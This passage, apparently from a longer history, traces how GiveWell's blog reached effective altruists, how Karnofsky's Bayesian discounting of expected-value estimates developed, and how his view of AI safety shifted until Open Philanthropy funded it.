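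Jacob Harold, who had run the initiative and had since moved to GuideStar, replied that reaching large numbers of donors was still worth attempting, and suggested that GiveWell and the effective altruism movement might be neglecting it. GiveWell had more or less chosen to focus on a smaller audience by February 2011, when Karnofsky wrote that its impact was growing rapidly "just from our niche audience" and that serving this audience came first. Because the blog needed a few thousand unusual readers, Hope Consulting's findings were much less discouraging for it than for anyone who hoped to change how Americans give.

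### Singer, LessWrong and MacAskill

Many of those readers came from the circles that became effective altruism. On 6 March 2009 GiveWell reviewed Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, which argues that people in rich countries should give far more to the world's poorest. The book featured GiveWell prominently, and the two complemented each other because readers convinced by Singer still had to choose a charity. The 2010 survey suggests that Singer greatly increased GiveWell's audience, but there is no similar evidence that GiveWell's review did much to increase his.

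Karnofsky also sought out this audience. In 2010 he joined a discussion of GiveWell on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and decision-making, and introduced himself as a frequent reader of the site. He thought Charity Navigator was much better known in general, but that GiveWell had a higher profile on LessWrong. He credited GiveWell's profile there to five people, including Carl Shulman and Razib Khan, who both also commented on the GiveWell Blog.

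One participant brought up the astroturfing of 2007. Karnofsky said GiveWell regretted it and pointed to the public list of its mistakes. Someone replied that GiveWell had lasted longer than it would have if its founders were only in it for themselves, and that they deserved the benefit of the doubt. Another commenter, a student who had defended GiveWell, then disclosed on Karnofsky's advice that he had an informal agreement to work there from mid-2011. The conversation probably won GiveWell some donors, but it took place on someone else's website, so it is better evidence of Karnofsky's influence than of the blog's.

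William MacAskill, who had co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, was a more demanding reader. In late 2012 he questioned GiveWell's decision to recommend GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and observed that GiveWell's blog and website kept promising more information. His *Some General Concerns About GiveWell* (2012) appeared on Giving What We Can's blog on Christmas Eve and began with the long-run effects of aid. He wrote that many of his concerns applied to Giving What We Can as well, and that he was raising them partly because "we draw heavily on GiveWell's own research". This is some of the best evidence of GiveWell's part in the movement, because it comes from a critic who had co-founded one of the movement's main organisations. But he was referring to GiveWell's research, and the blog was only one of the places where GiveWell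 published it.

Other people in the movement took GiveWell's openness as a standard. *CEA does not seem to be credibly high impact* complained that the Centre for Effective Altruism, unlike GiveWell, was not very open about where it spent money or what it was trying to achieve. The centre was the umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Karnofsky had originally argued that foundations should publish everything, but by then effective altruists were applying his argument to each other.

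GiveWell was slower to use the movement's name. According to its list of posts, GiveWell published *Effective altruism* on 13 August 2013, after more than 600 posts on other subjects. *Excited altruism* followed a week later. Its title recalls Karnofsky's complaint in his first post about people who see giving as self-sacrifice.

### How effective altruists first heard of the movement

Few effective altruists discovered the movement through GiveWell. Of 813 people surveyed in 2014, 39 (4.8%) had first heard of it through GiveWell and 255 through LessWrong. Since GiveWell was already well known on LessWrong, some of those 255 had probably also come across its work there.

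*EA Survey 2022* lists GiveWell among the sources that had become less common. Personal contacts were the most common source at 22.6%, ahead of 80,000 Hours at 13.5%. Another 13.1% of respondents named a book, article or blog post. Some of these could have been GiveWell posts, so the figures for GiveWell may miss some of the blog's readers. In 2024, personal contacts were at 17.9% and 80,000 Hours at almost 16%.

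The answer is very different when people are asked what drew them further in. Moss, in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, found that 42.7% of respondents called GiveWell important for getting them involved. Only 80,000 Hours ranked higher, at 47.8%, and personal contacts came third, at 34.8%. It seems that people usually heard of effective altruism somewhere else, and GiveWell then gave them a reason to take it seriously or simply a place to donate.

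These surveys reach people who consider themselves part of the movement and are willing to fill in a questionnaire. They leave out anyone who read the blog and gave to a charity but never joined the movement, a group that may include most of GiveWell's donors. Their questions also cover GiveWell as a whole, so the answers don't distinguish people who read the blog from people who used only the list of top charities.

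### Readers who acted

A few readers described what they did after reading GiveWell's work. Doug S. wrote in a comment on the January 2010 traffic post that he had given $650 to PSI, a health charity, "after reading about it here". He donated through PSI's own website, so GiveWell would probably not have known about the gift without his comment. "Here" could mean the blog or the whole GiveWell site.

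GiveWell named Turner and Phil Steinmeyer as donors with no earlier connection to it who spent a lot of their own time checking its research before giving to VillageReach. Turner later guessed that the questions he asked charities about his 2009 donation had cost them several hundred dollars, mostly in staff time. In February 2010 GiveWell knew of only five to ten other donors who had reviewed much of its research and discussed it at length.

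In *Give-Well and Deciding who to Give To* (2010), Jeff Kaufman assumed a duty to give and asked where the money would do the most good. GiveWell was the only organisation he could find that published evaluations of how well charities' programmes worked. In *Haiti & charity* (2010), Khan passed on the GiveWell Blog's advice on the Haiti earthquake to a reader of Secular Right, a conservative blog, who wanted to avoid funding religious or left-wing causes.

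A lawyer named Evan, who wrote to GiveWell about the same earthquake, called its material "pretty helpful and persuasive". But his firm then offered to match donations to the Red Cross or Doctors Without Borders, and he doubted that any other charity could be more than twice as good. GiveWell's *Can choosing the right charity double your impact?* answered that the best programmes could easily be more than twice as good. One of its examples was deworming at $3 per DALY, the DCP2 figure in which GiveWell later found errors. The post warned Evan that such figures were best cases.

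The best-known early participant is Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. GiveWell published his guest post *My donation for 2009* on 3 June 2010, more than a decade before he co-founded the company. In February 2011, Turner mentioned a "Dario", presumably Amodei, as another donor who checked charities himself, which suggests that other regulars knew him. The post explains his charitable giving and is not evidence that the blog led him to work on AI.

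## From charity reviews to the funding of AI safety

On 29 June 2010, less than four weeks after Amodei's guest post, GiveWell published a short answer to readers' questions about artificial intelligence. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think donors should support the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on making future AI systems safe and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had known its arguments since 2007, when he began meeting people such as Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, the institute's president by 2010.

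In the comments, Paul Crowley asked how any charity for people alive today could compete with one that reduced the risk of human extinction even slightly. Karnofsky accepted the logic but knew of no project he could expect to reduce the risk. Nick Beckstead compared the problem to voting, where a single vote might have a one in 10 million chance of deciding a US election but can still be sensible to cast if the result affects millions of people. Karnofsky answered that small odds didn't bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but he had no estimate of the institute's chance of success. He compared giving without one to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

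### The Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky gave the full argument in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He was criticizing people who multiplied rough guesses together and donated wherever the product was highest. Will Crouch of Giving What We Can had taken the DCP2 figure for deworming, assumed that the charity Deworm the World wasted a quarter of its money, and concluded that the charity was still worth recommending at $4.60 per DALY. GiveWell published its corrections to the DCP2 figure a month after Karnofsky's post.

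Karnofsky argued that a donor should weigh an estimate against what they would have expected without it, and give it less weight the rougher it is. His example was BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website that gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews would therefore score 3.97, while one with a hundred would score 4.88.

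Charities have no count of reviews, so GiveWell asked Amodei to work out the mathematics for a more general case. Suppose a donor's expectation before seeing any estimate, called the prior, is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The donor then sees an estimate x, whose error is also normally distributed, with standard deviation e. By Bayes's rule, the donor should now expect a value of:

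(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted value is an average of m and x, each weighted by its precision. Suppose m and s are both 1 and x is 100, so the charity looks a hundred times better than average. The adjusted value is then 50.5 if the error is 1, but only about 2 if the error is 10.

To deal with the mugger, Karnofsky assumed that the error grows with the size of the claim. With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an error as large as the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls towards zero, so past that point a more extravagant threat deserves less attention. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, from November, extended the model to several independent, equally rough estimates that agree. With K estimates the adjusted value is KX/(X² + K), which peaks at half the square root of K, so the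 maximum is twice as high with four estimates as with one. Karnofsky used this result to argue for checking a charity from many angles instead of refining a single calculation.

Shulman objected that nobody could really hold such a prior. On a bell curve, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the average is less than one in hundreds of billions. A donor with that prior could never accept, even with hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than ordinary charity. The donor would also have to deny that humanity had colonised the galaxy, even after seeing it happen, because such a large future would make some past work against extinction immensely valuable. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument".

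He wanted a prior with a fatter tail, in which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible. The choice of prior makes a large difference. The last column below uses a fat-tailed prior in which the chance of a charity's value exceeding X is 1/X², for every X above 1.

| Error in an estimate of 100 | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
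| 10 | 2 | 97 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |

Karnofsky agreed that a normally distributed prior was unreasonable. He defended a log-normal one, which is a bell curve on a scale of multiples, and believed that most fatter-tailed priors would lead to the same broad conclusions. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, thought that even the log-normal tail was too thin. On these numbers, a fat tail barely changes an estimate with an error of 10, as Shulman's objection implies, but an estimate with an error of 100 still counts for almost nothing, as Karnofsky said. So the formula couldn't settle whether to fund AI safety, because the answer depended on whether the case for it was a rough estimate or a wild guess.

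Karnofsky himself didn't rely much on the formula. He trusted his intuitions more than the framework and declined to put a number on his own prior for charities. Still, people who compare charities kept returning to the post long afterward. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discussed it as a proposed solution to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one whose value was overestimated.

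Amodei mostly sided with Karnofsky in the comments. He doubted he would ever face a real choice between a charity that reduced risks to humanity's survival and one that relieved poverty. The risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

### A wider search and a wealthy couple

Three weeks after the post on expected value, *Announcing GiveWell Labs* opened part of GiveWell's research to any cause. Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, explained that some promising projects needed a fixed sum, and GiveWell couldn't recommend them to the public because it didn't know whether a recommendation would raise $1,000 or $1 million. He also wanted to advise people who gave more than $1 million a year. They usually preferred to fund whole projects, which GiveWell couldn't offer them.

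GiveWell had also spent more than three years looking for charities that concentrated on proven programmes, and it didn't expect to find more top charities soon (Karnofsky 2012, *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*). Karnofsky had assumed that charities would have their own plans and look for funders who liked those plans, but they kept asking what GiveWell wanted to fund.

By then GiveWell had found its very large donors. Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, had founded Good Ventures in 2011 with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, published on the blog that December, she wrote that she had learned about GiveWell a year earlier from Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and had met Karnofsky through a mutual friend at about the same time. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. Good Ventures was now giving $750,000 to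 GiveWell's two top charities, two thirds of it to the Against Malaria Foundation and the rest to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. According to Good Ventures' *GiveWell — General Support*, it also gave GiveWell $50,000 for running costs.

In May 2012, GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* took up the question of which causes to consider. It said that at most big foundations, the philanthropist seemed to choose a cause "from the heart" and the staff then looked carefully for good grants within it. GiveWell guessed that the choice of cause made most of the difference to how much good a philanthropist did. This argument didn't favour AI, but it meant that GiveWell could no longer dismiss the subject for lying outside its field.

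GiveWell announced its partnership with Good Ventures in June, noting that Tuna and Moskovitz aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Some readers were uneasy about the new direction. In the comments on GiveWell's *Objections and concerns about our new direction*, Dean Echenberg warned that if GiveWell designed and funded its own projects, it would lose the great advantage of not having even an apparent conflict of interest. Singer worried that GiveWell was turning away from the work that had made its reputation. Karnofsky promised to keep recommended charities clearly separate from projects GiveWell had designed. He argued that if GiveWell could be open and systematic only where results were easy to measure, it had little chance of persuading other philanthropists to be open and systematic.

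GiveWell was franker about the money in a paper for its board that summer. Ordinary donors had given its top charities $3.25 million in 2011, and Good Ventures had since given those charities $1.1 million. Good Ventures also got GiveWell into meetings with foundations and scholars. GiveWell acknowledged that a closer relationship would make it harder to keep control of its research agenda and to convince donors that it had done so. It planned to tell the public that it remained free to criticise Good Ventures, and the board decided against a merger. GiveWell also proposed to do less to attract small donors, but to keep posting on the blog and answering comments whatever else it cut.

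The paper also said that the change of approach arose "independently of our relationship with Good Ventures", because GiveWell had been considering project funding since February 2011. The dates don't quite prove this. Tuna had met Karnofsky around the turn of that year, and he openly said that one reason for GiveWell Labs was to pursue seven-figure donors. But GiveWell was running out of charities that met its old criteria, and it would have faced that problem without her.

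### The case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky was meanwhile studying the Singularity Institute, mostly in his own time. In 2011 he discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported its work (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn suggested research on hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved, but conceded that nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was exactly his issue. Even the institute's need for money was unclear. He understood its staff to have implied in one interview that they had no room for more funding. They later said they did, but wouldn't spell out what the money was for.

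In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, not on the GiveWell Blog. He argued that the institute's plan was itself dangerous, because an AI built to pursue a supposedly friendly goal with all its power could do terrible harm if its designers had made a small mistake in the goal. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. It assumed that a very powerful AI would be an "agent" that acted for itself, but he thought such an AI could be a "tool" that left decisions to people, as Google Maps does when it shows drivers the best route and lets them decide whether to take it.

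His other complaints were that the organisation had few impressive achievements and few endorsements from people with relevant expertise, and that it resisted measurable tests of its ideas. He took the experts' silence to mean that they had good counterarguments and hadn't bothered to publish them. He also rejected the claim, common among the institute's supporters, that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity.

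Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and said that its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. A comment under the post listed recent improvements, including better use of the institute's free Google adverts, and described the institute as "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

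Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the point about tools. He argued that an AI that recommends plans still has to search through possible actions and rank them by some standard, and that if the plans are too complicated for people to check, a flawed standard is dangerous even when a human gives the final order. This is a strong reply, because people can only veto a bad plan if they can recognise it as bad. It didn't address Karnofsky's doubts about whether the institute could help.

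### How AI became a priority

GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked on AI. He heard that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for rejecting the questions. That August he discussed the far future and the choice of causes in a recorded call with Shulman, Beckstead and two others. Jeff Kaufman transcribed the call as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013).

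Karnofsky had still published little on the subject. In *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky said he knew Karnofsky's opinions mostly from an effective altruism conference and had seen no lengthy public statement of them. Karnofsky told him he preferred to think about global catastrophic risks in general and saw no sharp line between those that could end humanity and the rest. GiveWell began a brief investigation of AI risk the same month.

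*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published on 10 June 2014 according to GiveWell's list of posts, restated the 2011 argument without the formula. In sequence thinking, a person reasons through one chain of assumptions and accepts the result, however strange. In cluster thinking, the person looks at a question from many angles and limits the weight of any one uncertain argument. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions, which put the burden of proof on anyone who defended AI safety with a single dramatic calculation.

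Sixteen days later, *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* treated AI as a candidate whose place depended on whether so few people were working on the problem because there were good grounds for confidence or because it had been neglected. Karnofsky guessed that it had been neglected, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. According to The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, catastrophic risks were by then one of four broad areas that interested Tuna and Moskovitz, along with US policy, international aid and science.

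Karnofsky later explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, what settled the question for him. The biggest surprise was the reception of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and found it similar to what the institute had been saying for years, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem in giving AI systems the right goals. The critics' arguments seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had no unstated counterarguments.

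According to the blog's update of 11 March 2015, the conference had made AI a serious contender, but Karnofsky worried that he might be too late. Elon Musk had promised $10 million for research on AI safety, and the publicity that had persuaded Karnofsky might have persuaded other funders. During 2015 he also came to expect very powerful AI much sooner. In 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

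Open Philanthropy soon made large grants, giving about $1.2 million in 2015 to the research programme that Musk was funding and about $5.6 million in 2016 for a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. It also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite having a low opinion of MIRI's research. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* quotes the verdict that the output under review was comparable to one to three years' work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student", and calls that verdict "bemusingly unfair".

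In March 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. By 2023 Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had passed $300 million. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, in 2025.

### Whether the blog led to the grants

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, called his change of mind "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. But he didn't attribute the change to an argument on the GiveWell Blog in either of his accounts of it. He gave most weight to the reaction to Bostrom's book, the conference and what his friends in AI told him. His reading of history also made him less suspicious of ideas that nobody could test quickly.

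These are Karnofsky's own recollections, and he may have underestimated the influence of the people around him. He described his changing social circle as a relatively minor factor, though he mentioned that he shared a house with Beckstead, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and lived with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. He had become convinced about AI before that grant, so these ties can't explain his interest in the cause, but they make it harder to know why he chose OpenAI.

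Karnofsky kept much of the blog's reasoning when he changed his mind about AI safety. In 2011 he had wanted to discount claims that rested on a tiny, unknowable probability. He later found, largely through conversations, that the people he most respected at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford rarely argued that way, and thought they could defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them. Beckstead had made a similar point in the blog's comments in August 2010. Karnofsky still thought wild guesses should be discounted, but he no longer regarded the case for AI safety as one.

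Tuna and Moskovitz made grants on this scale possible. Karnofsky seems to have influenced them more than they influenced him. Tuna told the Washington Post that she had come to philanthropy with "a blank slate", and nothing in these documents suggests that she or Moskovitz pushed him towards AI. The blog may have added to his influence, since Tuna admired GiveWell's openness and the amount of commentary it had published, but she had found GiveWell through Singer's book and met Karnofsky through a friend.

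In *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued that GiveWell had earned its reputation by recommending charities on evidence that donors could check, and that Open Philanthropy had then used that reputation to make bets that nobody could check. In his view, the movement treated the money and support it attracted as proof of its success. He compared this to a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money is presented as profit.

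The comparison to a Ponzi scheme is unfair in one respect, because such a scheme depends on hiding what happens to the money. GiveWell had announced the change on its blog, invited objections and promised to keep the speculative projects separate from its top charities. It separated from Open Philanthropy two months after Hoffman's essay. Tuna had also sat on GiveWell's board for years and could judge its work from the inside.

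His point about evidence is harder to answer. When Karnofsky listed the effective altruists' accomplishments in 2016, he included the attention they had brought to AI risk and the donors and job candidates they had attracted for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He admitted that it was too early to judge the long-run effects of most of their work, and that people might later decide the early work on AI had been of little use.
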